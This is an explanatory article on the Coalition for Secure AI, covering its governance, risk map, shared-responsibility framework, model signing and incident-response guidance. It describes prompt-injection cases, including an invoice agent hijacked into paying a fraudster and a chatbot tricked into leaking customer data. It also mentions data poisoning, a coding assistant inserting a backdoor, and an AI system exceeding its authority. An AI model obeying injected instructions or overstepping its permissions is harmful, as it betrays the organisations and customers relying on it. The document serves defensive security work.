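# The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI): its organisation, its guidance and its link to Google's Secure AI Framework

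## What the coalition is, who runs it and what it covers

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project that publishes free guidance and tools for protecting AI systems against attack. OASIS Open, a non-profit consortium for technical standards and open-source software, hosts the project and sets its procedural rules. Sponsors, most of them technology companies, fund it and hold nearly all the votes on its board. CoSAI is separate from the similarly named COSAiS, a set of "control overlays" that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses to adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI.

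### The launch and the sponsors

The founders announced CoSAI at the Aspen Security Forum on 18 July 2024 in response to what they saw as scattered security advice for AI. In the launch release, OASIS (2024) said that developers faced "a patchwork of guidelines and standards which are often inconsistent and siloed" and that even experienced organisations found it hard to judge the risks specific to AI. The founders proposed to pool their methods and publish them for everyone. Google had introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023, and it presented the coalition as the next step in that work in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*.

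CoSAI had fourteen founding sponsors. Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal joined at the higher Premier tier. The other eight were Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Chainguard, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz.

The Premier tier has changed a good deal since then:

| Date | Premier sponsors |
| --- | --- |
| July 2024 | Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal |
| July 2025 | EY, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks, PayPal, Protect AI, Snyk, Trend Micro, Zscaler |
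| February 2026 | EY, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal, Snyk, Trend Micro, Zscaler |
| Latest board list (undated, after Meta joined) | EY, Google, Humana, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal, Trend Micro |

Intel is the only founder that these lists show leaving the tier. It stayed on as a General Sponsor, and OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025) quotes it as one. The last row comes from CoSAI's *Leadership Team*, which adds Humana, a US health insurer, to the Premier seats and no longer lists Snyk or Zscaler there. A sponsor may leave its seat empty, so a missing name doesn't prove that the company stopped paying.

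Total membership grew fast and then levelled off. OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Palo Alto Networks and Snyk* (2025) reported 45 partner organisations in June 2025, and its *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) reported "more than 40" eight months later. Membership is not exclusive. Muncaster's *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (2026) reported that NVIDIA launched a separate Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026.

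### The four workstreams

Standing groups called workstreams write the guidance. CoSAI began with three and added the fourth in June 2025.

- **Workstream 1, Software Supply Chain Security for AI Systems**, works on how the recipient of a model can check who trained it, how they handled it and whether anyone has altered it since.
- **Workstream 2, Preparing Defenders for a Changing Cybersecurity Landscape**, advises security teams on what to invest in as businesses and attackers both take up AI.
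- **Workstream 3, AI Security Risk Governance**, builds a catalogue of risks and controls (a control is a measure that prevents, limits or detects a risk), with a checklist and scorecard for assessing an organisation's readiness.
- **Workstream 4, Secure Design Patterns for Agentic Systems**, develops designs for AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by calling tools and acting on other systems.

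Much of the work now happens in smaller special interest groups. In its second-anniversary review, CoSAI (2026) listed three under Workstream 3 alone: one for its risk map, one for AI-assisted programming, and one for dividing security duties among the companies involved in an AI system.

### Security, as distinct from safety

CoSAI uses "AI security" to mean protecting an AI system from theft, tampering, misuse and unauthorised access. AI safety is the wider aim of making the system's behaviour harmless, and CoSAI leaves most of that to others.

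In CoSAI's *OP Charter*, the founders limited the project to security risks specific to AI systems. The risks they listed include model theft, data poisoning, prompt injection and attacks on privacy. In data poisoning, an attacker slips altered or invented examples into the training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the model follows them instead of its user's. Privacy attacks include membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data.

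The founders also listed what CoSAI was not meant to cover: misinformation, hallucinations, hateful or abusive content, bias, the generation of malware or phishing content, and anything else in what they called "content safety". CoSAI has kept to this in later work. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), its paper on how companies should identify agents and limit their permissions, excludes content safety mechanisms and model training practices.

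Two cases show the limits of CoSAI's scope. Suppose a company uses an agent to process invoices, and a fraudster sends an invoice with a hidden instruction. The agent reads the invoice, changes a supplier's bank details and starts a payment to the fraudster. This is in scope because an outsider has taken over authority that the company gave to its own system. CoSAI uses nearly the same story as its first example of how agents fail.

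If a user asks a chatbot to write a phishing email and it complies, the case is outside CoSAI's scope, even though the email may do more damage than the invoice. Nobody has broken into the system, which did what its legitimate user wanted. The victim has no connection to the system, and the remedy is to change what the model refuses to do.

Some cases are only partly within CoSAI's scope. A user may trick a chatbot out of its refusals to get a phishing email, which looks like an attack on a safeguard, although the email itself is excluded content. Some of CoSAI's planned work is also near the limit of its scope. Its *Mission and Scope* lists recommendations for preventing abuse of public language models among Workstream 2's deliverables, and "responsible scaling policies" among those proposed for Workstream 3. That is an AI safety term for commitments that tie a developer's safeguards to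 how capable its models become. Workstream 2 also deals with malware written by a model, as something for defenders to prepare for, but under the charter's wording, getting the model to refuse to write it is outside CoSAI's scope.

More recently, CoSAI has also addressed a standard worry in AI safety, that a model will exceed its authority with no attacker involved. When it announced its paper *Zero Trust for AI Systems* in September 2026, CoSAI described "the newest category of insider threat: the AI system itself". It approaches the problem as a security engineer would, by keeping decisions about permission outside the model.

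CoSAI can't easily widen its scope. Under OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022), a project's board may amend the project's binding scope only to remove an ambiguity or to narrow it. A vote to add bias or misinformation would break that rule. However, the scope binds only documents on the way to becoming formal standards, so an ordinary CoSAI paper could go beyond it without breaking the rules.

### Who decides

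The Project Governing Board has final approval. Each sponsor may appoint one voting member, and the Technical Steering Committee, which oversees the workstreams, sends one more. Premier and General sponsors have equal votes.

*CoSAI TSC and Workstream Governance* (CoSAI, 2024), which the board last updated in October 2025, allows every Premier sponsor and every founding sponsor to name one member of the steering committee. A company that joined later as a General Sponsor therefore pays a fee and has a vote on the board but has no guaranteed place on the committee. Intel may still name a member because it is a founder. The committee began work in October 2024, and its members elected J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic as co-chairs, according to OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee* (2024).

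Organisations that don't sponsor CoSAI can hold a few committee seats, which the board fills by consensus. The minimum is two seats in total, and the maximum is one per active workstream. The governance document still refers to three workstreams, but a fourth has been added, so the maximum should now be four.

The first of these seats went to OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities. In *CosAI welcomes OWASP!*, van der Veer (2025) told OWASP's board that CoSAI's board had agreed unanimously in March 2025 to invite it. By July 2026 CoSAI was also welcoming the AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, and the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes guidance on cloud security. The founders had already named both alliances in the charter as groups whose work CoSAI should avoid duplicating.

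The committee must choose its board representative from the non-sponsor seats. This gives non-sponsors a vote on the board and prevents any company from getting a second vote.

Technical participation is free. Anyone can comment on a draft or report an error, and anyone who signs a contributor licence agreement can propose changes to the text. Workstream leads do not have to come from a sponsor.

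A paper goes through these stages:

1. Contributors draft it in a public repository. For most decisions they use "lazy consensus", under which a proposal passes if nobody objects in time. Major changes should stay open for comment for at least seven working days.
2. When the contributors agree that the paper is finished, the workstream leads request a five-day review by the committee and the board together. Lazy consensus no longer applies at this point.
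3. The committee holds a formal majority vote.
4. The board then runs a call for consensus lasting three to five days, and may hold a vote instead.

OASIS's general rules also require fourteen days' notice to contributors before a board may approve an official release. The committee approved the paper on agent identity on 20 March 2026, and CoSAI announced it four weeks later, on 17 April.

### Vendors and their own rules

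Companies that sell AI or AI security fund CoSAI, vote on its papers and supply most of the people who lead the writing. OASIS named six workstream leads in its two press releases from mid-2025. Five worked for sponsors (Cisco, Cohere, IBM, Trend Micro and Wiz), and the sixth, Sarah Novotny, was an independent consultant.

Some of these companies are open about their commercial interest. On CoSAI's first anniversary, the security firm Opal linked its support for the coalition to its platform, which helps customers keep track of agents. CoSAI's paper on agent identity later advised companies to register and monitor every agent they run. This is sensible advice that a disinterested expert would probably give too. But Opal sells a product for doing this, and a reader can't tell from the text whether anyone's sales plans influenced the advice. OASIS also promotes sponsorship as a marketing opportunity,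 listing among its benefits the chance to "attract prospects by promoting your use cases on the Project website".

Several safeguards limit sponsors' influence. No legal entity may hold more than one voting seat on the committee, and Premier sponsors get no extra vote on the board for their money. Official business and technical discussion must take place on publicly visible tools with public archives. CoSAI releases its documents under CC-BY 4.0 and its code under the Apache License 2.0, so a critic can copy a paper, change what looks self-serving and publish the result. Some sponsors with board members, including Humana, PayPal and Thomson Reuters, are not AI security vendors and have reason to dislike advice that only raises their costs.

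These rules protect CoSAI fairly well against capture by one company, but much less against an interest that most of the sponsors share, because non-sponsors have only one vote on the board and a handful on the committee.

CoSAI's openness is also limited. On 28 August 2026 it held a working session on a draft specification for agent identity under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. This may have helped participants speak frankly, but outsiders can't learn which company argued for what.

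The strongest legal protection under the OASIS rules applies only to documents that the board has approved as Project Specifications, a formal category that doesn't include ordinary CoSAI papers. For Project Specifications, contributors and board members promise not to enforce certain patents against people who implement the work.

### What "standard" means at OASIS

CoSAI and its sponsors often speak of setting standards. At OASIS the word has a narrower meaning. In its Technical Committees, which are another kind of group that it hosts, OASIS separates "Standards Track" documents from "Non-Standards Track" ones such as explanatory notes. An Open Project like CoSAI can likewise publish official releases indefinitely without making a standard. To make one, it must follow the sequence that OASIS describes in its handbook for such projects:

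1. The board puts the text into a specification template, gives fourteen days' notice and approves it as a Project Specification Draft.
2. After another fourteen days' notice, the board approves it as a Project Specification in an electronic ballot. This takes a Special Majority Vote, a stricter test than the one for ordinary papers.
3. At least three organisations provide Statements of Use, in which each affirms that it has used or implemented the specification successfully.
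4. The board votes again, by Special Majority, to make it a Candidate OASIS Standard.
5. The public has sixty days to review it.
6. OASIS puts it to its whole membership in a Call for Consent. If nobody objects, it becomes an OASIS Standard, and OASIS may submit it to international bodies such as ISO.

The notice periods and the public review alone add up to 88 days. The third step is probably the hardest for a project like CoSAI, because it requires evidence of use, and a paper of general advice contains no specific requirements to conform to.

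CoSAI's published papers are voluntary guidance. CoSAI listed six of them in its July 2026 review and described none as a Project Specification or a draft of one. In the paper on agent identity, CoSAI tells organisations what they "MUST" and "SHOULD" do, using capitals as engineers do in formal standards. This wording can mislead, because a company has to follow the paper only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

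The closest to an exception is the Open Delegation & Identity Standard (ODIS), the draft that CoSAI discussed at the August session. It comes from Workstream 4 and sets out a common way to establish which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. CoSAI (2026) called ODIS an "open standard" in development in its account of the session and invited comments on the draft, but did not mention any of the OASIS stages. Participants saw two live demonstrations of working implementations, but neither can count towards the three Statements of Use yet, because those must refer to a Project Specification that the board has approved.

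## The risk map inherited from Google and the division of responsibility

CoSAI's risk map began at Google. In its original form, SAIF was a set of six general principles, which Google called core elements. Organisations should:

- extend their existing security measures to AI systems
- watch for attacks on those systems and prepare to respond
- automate defences to keep up with attackers
- use consistent controls across all their platforms
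- test their systems continually and adjust the controls to match
- judge each system's risks in the context of the business that uses it

An engineer can't tell from these principles which threats apply to a particular model. Google later added a map of an AI system with 15 named risks, and a short questionnaire that listed the risks most relevant to each user.

Google gave this material to CoSAI on 16 September 2025. OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) describes the gift as SAIF "data", including what is now the CoSAI Risk Map. Google kept the SAIF name and website, where it publishes its own version of the map, with an extension for AI agents in *Focus on Agents*.

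The two versions have since diverged. Google's main map still has 15 risks and two roles: model creators, who train models, and model consumers, who build products on them. CoSAI's map has 35 controls, which together address 36 named risks, including all 15 of Google's. About half of the 21 additions concern agents and their tools. The others include malicious code that runs when someone loads a model file, and tampering with the benchmarks developers use to evaluate models.

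CoSAI has also replaced Google's two roles, creator and consumer, with eight "personas": model provider, data provider, platform provider, model serving, agentic provider, application developer, governance and end user. The introduction to the map is out of date, giving the number of personas as seven and still referring in one place to creators and consumers.

### How the map works

CoSAI divides an AI system into four groups of components: data, infrastructure, model and application. Separate files list the components, risks, controls and personas in YAML, a text format that both people and software can read. Each control's entry lists the risks it reduces, the components it protects and the personas who should apply it. When a contributor edits a file, software checks that the links between entries are still consistent and redraws the diagrams.

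A reader can therefore start from any of the four lists. An application developer can select that persona in CoSAI's online explorer and see the risks and controls linked to it, and a large company can load the files into its own risk-management software. The explorer has replaced Google's questionnaire, which CoSAI has archived.

Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, a guided tour of the 15 risks, shows where each risk enters the system, where someone can encounter it, and where an organisation can reduce it. These are often different places. For example, an attacker can poison data before a developer collects it, and the damage may show only when the finished model misbehaves. The developer's best chance to stop it is in between, when filtering the data.

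### Theft of a model, traced through the map

Suppose an insurer adapts an open model to its own claims data and keeps the new weights in cloud storage. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Too many staff accounts can read the storage. An attacker steals one employee's password and copies the files.

On the map, this risk is called Model Exfiltration. It enters through weak security in the components that store the model or serve it (run it to answer requests), and the insurer can reduce it by hardening those components. Google links the first three controls in this table to the risk, and CoSAI has added the other two.

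| Control | What it would do for the insurer | Personas who should apply it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access controls | Cut the number of accounts that can read the weights | Model provider, data provider, model serving |
| Inventory management | Keep track of every copy, including old backups | Model provider, data provider |
| Secure-by-default tooling | Keep storage private unless someone deliberately opens it | Platform provider, model serving, agentic provider, application developer |
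| Isolated and confidential computing | Stop outsiders from reading the weights while the model runs | Platform provider, model serving, agentic provider, application developer |
| Integrity management | Show whether anyone has altered the files | Model provider, data provider, model serving |

Another seven controls, such as threat detection and incident response, apply to every risk on the map.

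Access controls matter most here, and the insurer is responsible for them because it serves the model and because CoSAI counts a company that tunes a model as a model provider. The last two controls would have done little against this thief. Confidential computing protects a model while it is running, but the attacker took the files from storage. Model signing, which is part of integrity management, reveals tampering but doesn't prevent copying, and a stolen copy would still pass the check. The map links all five controls to theft but doesn't show which would help most in a given case.

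Google expects model creators to use secure-by-default tooling. CoSAI's list of personas for the same control omits the model provider, even though the control covers training and storage. The insurer would still find the control because it serves its own model, but a firm that only trains models could miss it when filtering the map by persona.

Google's *Risks* gives the leak of Meta's Llama model as a real example of this risk. Meta had released the weights to approved researchers in 2023, and someone then posted them publicly. Better storage security at Meta would not have stopped a recipient from sharing a copy. Google distinguishes theft of the files from reverse engineering, in which an attacker sends a model thousands of queries and trains an imitation on the answers. The remedy for reverse engineering is to limit access to the application, for example by capping the number of queries.

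Omar Santos, co-chair of CoSAI's board, has proposed a four-phase method for applying the map in an organisation. As CoSAI summarises it, the method runs from risk assessment by persona to "DevSecOps integration", which means building security checks into the normal process of writing and releasing software. The insurer would find from the assessment that it holds at least two personas. It could then add a check to its release process that blocks deployment of any model whose weights the whole company can read.

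### Mappings to other frameworks

Many security teams already report against some other list, so CoSAI has cross-referenced its map to four of them:

- MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations
- STRIDE, Microsoft's six categories of threat to software, such as tampering and denial of service
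- OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on large language models

CoSAI (2025) drew up the first mappings in November 2025 for 15 risks and eight controls. It described them as a best effort and "not authoritative". Some risks had no counterpart elsewhere. ATLAS, for example, covers attacks, so it has no entry for training on data without permission. CoSAI, in turn, had no risk matching OWASP's category for weaknesses in vector databases, which many chatbots use to look up documents. It has since added a risk for poisoning these databases.

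The mappings are useful for finding related material, but a company should check them before relying on them in an audit. CoSAI maps Model Exfiltration partly to an ATLAS technique for copying a model through its query interface, which Google counts as reverse engineering. CoSAI's key to the NIST codes also wrongly defines "MS" as Manage, whereas NIST uses MS for Measure and MG for Manage. For instance, CoSAI files the cleaning of training data under MS-2.7, but that NIST entry is about evaluating a system's security and resilience. Only 14 of the 35 controls have any mapping, including two of the five for model theft.

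### The AI Shared Responsibility Framework

The risk map assigns many controls to several personas at once. That is reasonable for a catalogue, but after an incident each company can assume that another was handling the problem. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), a separate document from Workstream 2 that the board approved in May 2026, proposes that every activity have exactly one accountable party.

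The idea comes from cloud computing, where the provider typically secures the data centre and the customer secures what it runs there. CoSAI extends this to five layers:

1. **AI Business and Usage**: rules for using the system, and compliance with regulations in the customer's industry.
2. **AI Information**: the data that the system may use, and employees' use of AI tools that nobody has approved.
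3. **AI Application**: the product itself, including its guardrails and its connections to other systems.
4. **AI Platform**: the computing services that host and run the model.
5. **AI Model Provider**: the model's training, testing and documentation.

For each component, tables list who is accountable for the result, who is responsible for doing the work and who gives support. The split depends on what the customer buys. A company that subscribes to a finished chatbot leaves most technical duties to the vendor, while one that runs a model on rented servers takes on nearly all of them.

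CoSAI also provides a plan for the first year. In the first 30 days, a company lists its AI systems and looks for duties assigned to no one. It then spends 90 days updating vendor contracts, putting controls in place and rehearsing its response to incidents. It should also ask vendors for evidence, such as security test results from a model provider or an independent audit report from a cloud company.

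The result is elaborate, with five layers, eight personas, four ways of buying AI and six levels of agent autonomy. Contributors to an earlier CoSAI proposal, *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, had asked whether the idea was "too complex to implement" and listed Microsoft's simpler model for its Azure cloud as an alternative.

### A chatbot that leaks customer data

CoSAI tests the framework on a chatbot with access to a customer database. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past the guardrails, and the chatbot reveals personal data. CoSAI divides the duties like this:

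| Party | What it is accountable for |
| --- | --- |
| Model provider | The model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and documenting its known weaknesses |
| Platform provider | Isolating customers from one another, to contain the damage |
| Application developer | Guardrails, input checks and limits on the data the chatbot can reach |
| Deploying organisation | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access, and incident procedures |

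If a retailer built the chatbot itself on a model that another firm owns and hosts, the retailer would be both the application developer and the deploying organisation, so most of the practical duties would fall on it. This seems right, because only the retailer could have stopped the chatbot from reading every customer's record. The model firm's main duty is harder to enforce. Google calls prompt injection an inherent risk of AI models, so no provider can promise to remove it, and a firm might argue it had done enough by documenting the weakness.

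The framework is less clear about the filter that should have caught the personal data in the output. CoSAI's tables make the model provider accountable for "content filtering and moderation" and the application developer accountable for "application safety systems". Its persona descriptions assign output checks to both the application developer and whoever serves the model. The retailer and the model firm could each cite the framework to blame the other, although CoSAI wrote it to prevent such disputes.

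CoSAI also departs from its own rule in other places. For the most autonomous agents, it gives the agent provider and the application developer "shared accountability". Its summary table lists all five layers as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed" for customers who rent basic computing infrastructure. A company that adopts the framework will have to settle these points with its vendors.

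Working through the tables before launch is still worthwhile because it requires the retailer to decide whether the chatbot needs the whole database or only the current customer's record. That decision would probably prevent more harm than dividing blame exactly afterwards.

### Likelihood, cost and legal force

The map doesn't estimate how often a risk occurs or how much loss it causes. The theft of a leading laboratory's best model and the theft of a small firm's spam filter fall under the same entry, with the same controls. CoSAI deliberately left scores out of the explorer. This avoids false precision, but a company that can afford only three controls can't tell from the map which three to buy. The number of controls linked to a risk doesn't help either, because five controls may protect no better than one. To set priorities, a company needs its own estimates of the likelihood and loss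 from each risk, and of how far each control reduces them.

The framework's main limit is that, as CoSAI states, it "does not define consequences for accountability failures" and leaves those to law, contracts and company policy. The retailer could ask the model firm to accept CoSAI's division of duties in their contract. A large bank might win such a clause, but a small shop that accepts a vendor's standard terms online probably couldn't.

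Courts also decide for themselves who pays. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026) gives the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. An agreement with its suppliers might have helped the airline recover the money, but the passenger's claim would still have been against the airline.

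The law is less settled further up the supply chain. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability for AI agents remain, especially for model developers. Customers may therefore carry losses they did little to cause. Trent (2026), in *The Shared Responsibility Model Is a Shared Blame Model*, similarly complains that cloud providers design defaults and interfaces that make mistakes easy, while customers bear the consequences. The retailer is in much the same position because it has most of the duties but knows less about the model than the firm that trained it.

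The European Union has gone further, but only on how a company divides responsibility among its own people. Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk, including oversight and assurance, according to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department. Because these duties are internal, the code would not settle a dispute between the retailer and its model supplier.

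### Use outside CoSAI

There is little public evidence that anyone outside the coalition uses either work. *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Chuvala, June 2026) applies the framework's five layers to Anthropic's products. Chuvala is not among the framework's named contributors, so this looks like independent use, but it is one person's exercise and doesn't show that Anthropic or its customers divide their duties this way. *CoSAI Wizards*, an online tool based on a draft of the framework, is hosted under an account name that matches the name of Bill Stout, one of the framework's editors.

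Less than a month after CoSAI's board approved the framework, the Cloud Security Alliance released a competing division of duties for agents, the *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026). If a customer adopts one scheme and its vendor the other, they will have to reconcile the two before agreeing on who does what.

CoSAI had published no numbered release of the risk map by April 2026, so a company citing it in a contract or an audit would have to specify a dated copy. No independent study appears to have tested whether organisations that use the map suffer fewer breaches, or whether clear accountability "eliminates finger-pointing during incidents", as CoSAI claims.

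## Model signing, AI-written code and incident response

CoSAI's responsibility framework advises companies to ask their AI vendors for evidence that the vendors have met their responsibilities. Much of this evidence is hard to check, because a model's files don't show who made them or who has handled them since. Workstream 1 proposes cryptographic signatures as a partial solution, and Workstream 2 prepares security teams for attacks that succeed despite such safeguards.

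### The AI supply chain

Several teams or companies usually work on a model before it reaches users. Google (2025) describes at least three stages: one team trains a large base model, another fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular task), and developers then build the result into an application. Between stages, the model is often stored on a hub, an online library such as Hugging Face where others can download it.

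Workstream 1's first paper, CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), lists threats along this chain, including these:

| Stage | Example of an attack | Main defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Someone posts malicious text where web crawlers will collect it | Records of every source and every change to the data |
| Base model | An insider alters a checkpoint (a copy saved during training) and forces training to restart from it | Signed checkpoints and limits on access |
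| Fine-tuned model | A team unknowingly starts from a base model that someone has tampered with | Checking the base model before using it |
| Hub | An attacker uploads a file in a format, such as Python's pickle, that can run code when it loads | Safer file formats and signatures |
| Application | An attacker uses an outside document for prompt injection | Filters and control over data sources |

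An insider can make a model worse without adding false data, by changing how much each of the developer's chosen sources counts in training. For example, a developer might give high-confidence sources 80%, trusted news 15% and forums 5%, and an insider could raise the forums' share. CoSAI also warns against assuming that a model is safe because a company built it in-house, since an employee with access to storage can change the model's weights and leave few traces.

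In a June 2025 paper, CoSAI argued that existing frameworks, including Google's SAIF, paid too little attention to where models come from. Google donated its SAIF data three months later. The paper is useful as a checklist but reads like a draft in places. The approved version still has a placeholder in capitals where a link to further material should be.

### How model signing works

In CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), Workstream 1 proposes that whoever produces a model should publish signed claims about it, known as attestations. There are three kinds:

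- **Integrity**: these are the exact files that the producer released.
- **Provenance**: the producer made the model by a stated process from stated inputs, such as a particular base model and dataset.
- **Other properties**: the model has some further characteristic, such as a certain score on a benchmark.

Every claim names the person or organisation making it. The integrity claim is the simplest, and it works like this:

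1. The producer's software computes a hash of each file. A hash is a short string calculated from the file's contents. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
2. The software lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The producer signs the manifest with a private key that only it holds. The signature is "detached", meaning that it sits in a separate file, so the producer doesn't have to alter the model and the same method works for every format.
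4. The recipient checks that the signer is someone it trusts and that the signature is valid. It then computes the hashes again from its own copy and compares them with the manifest.

Suppose a laboratory signs a model made up of four files and uploads it to a hub. An attacker breaks into the hub and replaces one of the two weight files. A hospital then downloads the model and checks it (the hashes here are invented and shortened):

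| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the hospital's copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First weight file | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| Second weight file | a94b… | 03d7… |
| Configuration | 58f0… | 58f0… |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model | e26d… | e26d… |

One hash differs, so the whole model fails verification. The attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but the laboratory's signature would no longer match it. If the attacker signed the new manifest with another key, the hospital would see that the signer was not the laboratory. The attacker's best option is probably to delete the signature and hope that the hospital accepts unsigned models. The hospital therefore needs a rule to reject unsigned models, as well as software to check signatures.

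CoSAI advises producers to sign a model as soon as they finish training it, because an insider could otherwise change it before release. It advises recipients to check the signature after downloading the model and ideally again just before loading it into memory.

CoSAI recommends OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) as the file format. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. A single OMS signature can cover weights, configuration files and datasets. CoSAI considered several alternatives and found them too slow for large models, too complex or too closely tied to one company's cloud. Its recommendation is not an independent endorsement, since three of the four people who presented OMS also worked on CoSAI's paper. This overlap matters less than it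 would for a commercial product, because anyone can use OMS for free.

OMS works with ordinary keys and certificates, but anyone who steals a long-lived key can sign malicious models in the owner's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need to keep such keys. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the producer logs in and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature in a log, where the producer can look for signatures it didn't authorise. Users can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

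### What a signature can't show

A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since the producer signed them, but they may already have been harmful at that point. If an attacker poisoned the laboratory's training data, the laboratory would sign the poisoned model in good faith and all four hashes would match.

The SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, is a good example from ordinary software. The attackers got into the system that SolarWinds used to build its software, and the company then signed the infected update itself and sent it to customers. CoSAI mistakenly cites the attack as a case of leaked signing keys.

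A trusted producer can also lie or make a mistake. It might sign a statement that it trained a model only on licensed data when it had used pirated books. The signature proves who made the statement, but the customer still has to decide whether to believe it.

CoSAI lets each organisation that uses a model choose whose claims to accept, and stop trusting a producer that turns out to have made a false one. This is reasonable, and it means no central authority has to approve every model. But it works only after someone discovers the problem, and CoSAI itself says that failures in AI systems are often subtle. Withdrawing trust may also be expensive for a company that has built all its products on one supplier's model.

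Signatures are more useful at that stage if they include provenance. Suppose the laboratory learns that one of its datasets was poisoned. If signed records show which models it trained on that dataset, and which models other companies derived from those, everyone affected can find out quickly, and each company doesn't have to work out its own exposure.

CoSAI sometimes overstates what signing can do. In the paper, it states that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". This can't be true in general, because a signature on a defective model is good evidence that the producer released it. In a blog post on the paper, CoSAI (2025) also claimed that automated verification "eliminates manual security reviews". A company that took this literally would have no defence against a model poisoned before signing. Elsewhere in the paper, CoSAI more carefully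 tells producers to combine signing with rigorous testing.

### Maturity levels and adoption

CoSAI sets out three levels at which an organisation can adopt signing. For the insurer in the earlier example, which fine-tunes an open model on its claims data, they would mean roughly this:

| Level | What the insurer would do |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | Sign its finished model and check the signature before using it |
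| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Link its signature to those of the base model and other inputs, so that it can trace a problem back to its source |
| 3. Structured attestations and policy integration | Attach signed details of training and testing, and have software automatically block any model that breaks company policy |

Most companies that can run a command-line tool can reach Level 1. The higher levels depend on other organisations. If the base model's developer signs only the finished files, the insurer can't trace its model back to the original training data, however good its own records are.

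NVIDIA provides the best evidence of adoption. According to CoSAI, every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has had an OMS signature. NVIDIA publishes each signature next to the model so that customers can check it. This shows that signing is practical for a large publisher, although NVIDIA also helped to design the format. The claim covers only NVIDIA's own models and doesn't include how many customers check the signatures, which matters more for security.

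Wider use of model signing depends heavily on model hubs. Sigstore designed its signing library so that Hugging Face and Kaggle could build it in and check models as people upload them. That would protect many users who would never check a model themselves, though they would have to trust the hub.

In October 2026 CoSAI introduced a separate guide, the Artifact Integrity Maturity Model (AIMM), to help organisations decide how much assurance they need. It opens with the example of a team that puts an unsigned model from a public hub into production, with nothing in the release process to prevent this. CoSAI evidently still considers this scenario realistic a year after its signing paper.

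### Code written by AI

Signed software can still be insecure if the developer's own tools have introduced a flaw. In April 2026 CoSAI discussed the case of an AI coding assistant that adds a backdoor, a hidden way into a program. CoSAI said the dominant practice at the time was to give coding assistants access to the entire codebase, so a bad change can appear anywhere in it.

In February 2026, CoSAI announced Cisco's donation of Project CodeGuard, a set of security rules for coding assistants. The assistant reads the rules as text alongside the developer's request. A rule might forbid writing a password directly into source code. The rules are meant to prevent vulnerabilities, which is usually cheaper than finding them later.

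Such rules probably help most with careless mistakes. They are weaker against prompt injection through a file the assistant reads, because the assistant may follow the attacker's instructions instead of the rules. An assistant can also misapply a rule or overlook it in a long task, so developers still need to review and scan the code.

To test the rules fairly, researchers would give one assistant the same tasks with and without the rules and count the vulnerabilities in each set of programs. They should also check that the programs work, since an assistant can avoid some flaws by leaving features out.

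### Preparing security teams

Workstream 2 began with a general paper for security teams, *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems, V 1.0* (2025). In it, CoSAI mainly criticises existing frameworks for being hard to put into practice. It argues that NIST's AI framework assumes ordinary software releases, although developers may update models continuously, and that MITRE ATLAS lists attacks but not how to respond to them.

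The most useful part explains how incident response changes when an AI system is the target. After an ordinary malware infection, a team can disconnect the computer, remove the malware and confirm that it is gone. An attack through natural language may leave no malware to remove. The team instead has to limit access to the model, filter its output and save the prompts and responses as evidence. Afterwards the team must work out which decisions the model influenced and monitor the model's behaviour for some time, because no single scan can show that it is back to normal.

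CoSAI also recommends using AI for defence, starting with low-risk jobs such as adding context to security alerts, where a human analyst checks the result. It warns that each such tool is a new target. A model that reads security logs could leak them, and an attacker could plant false data to mislead it.

### Responding to an incident

Three months later, Workstream 2 turned this advice into a detailed procedure, CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) presented the framework and the signing paper together as guidance for before and after an attack.

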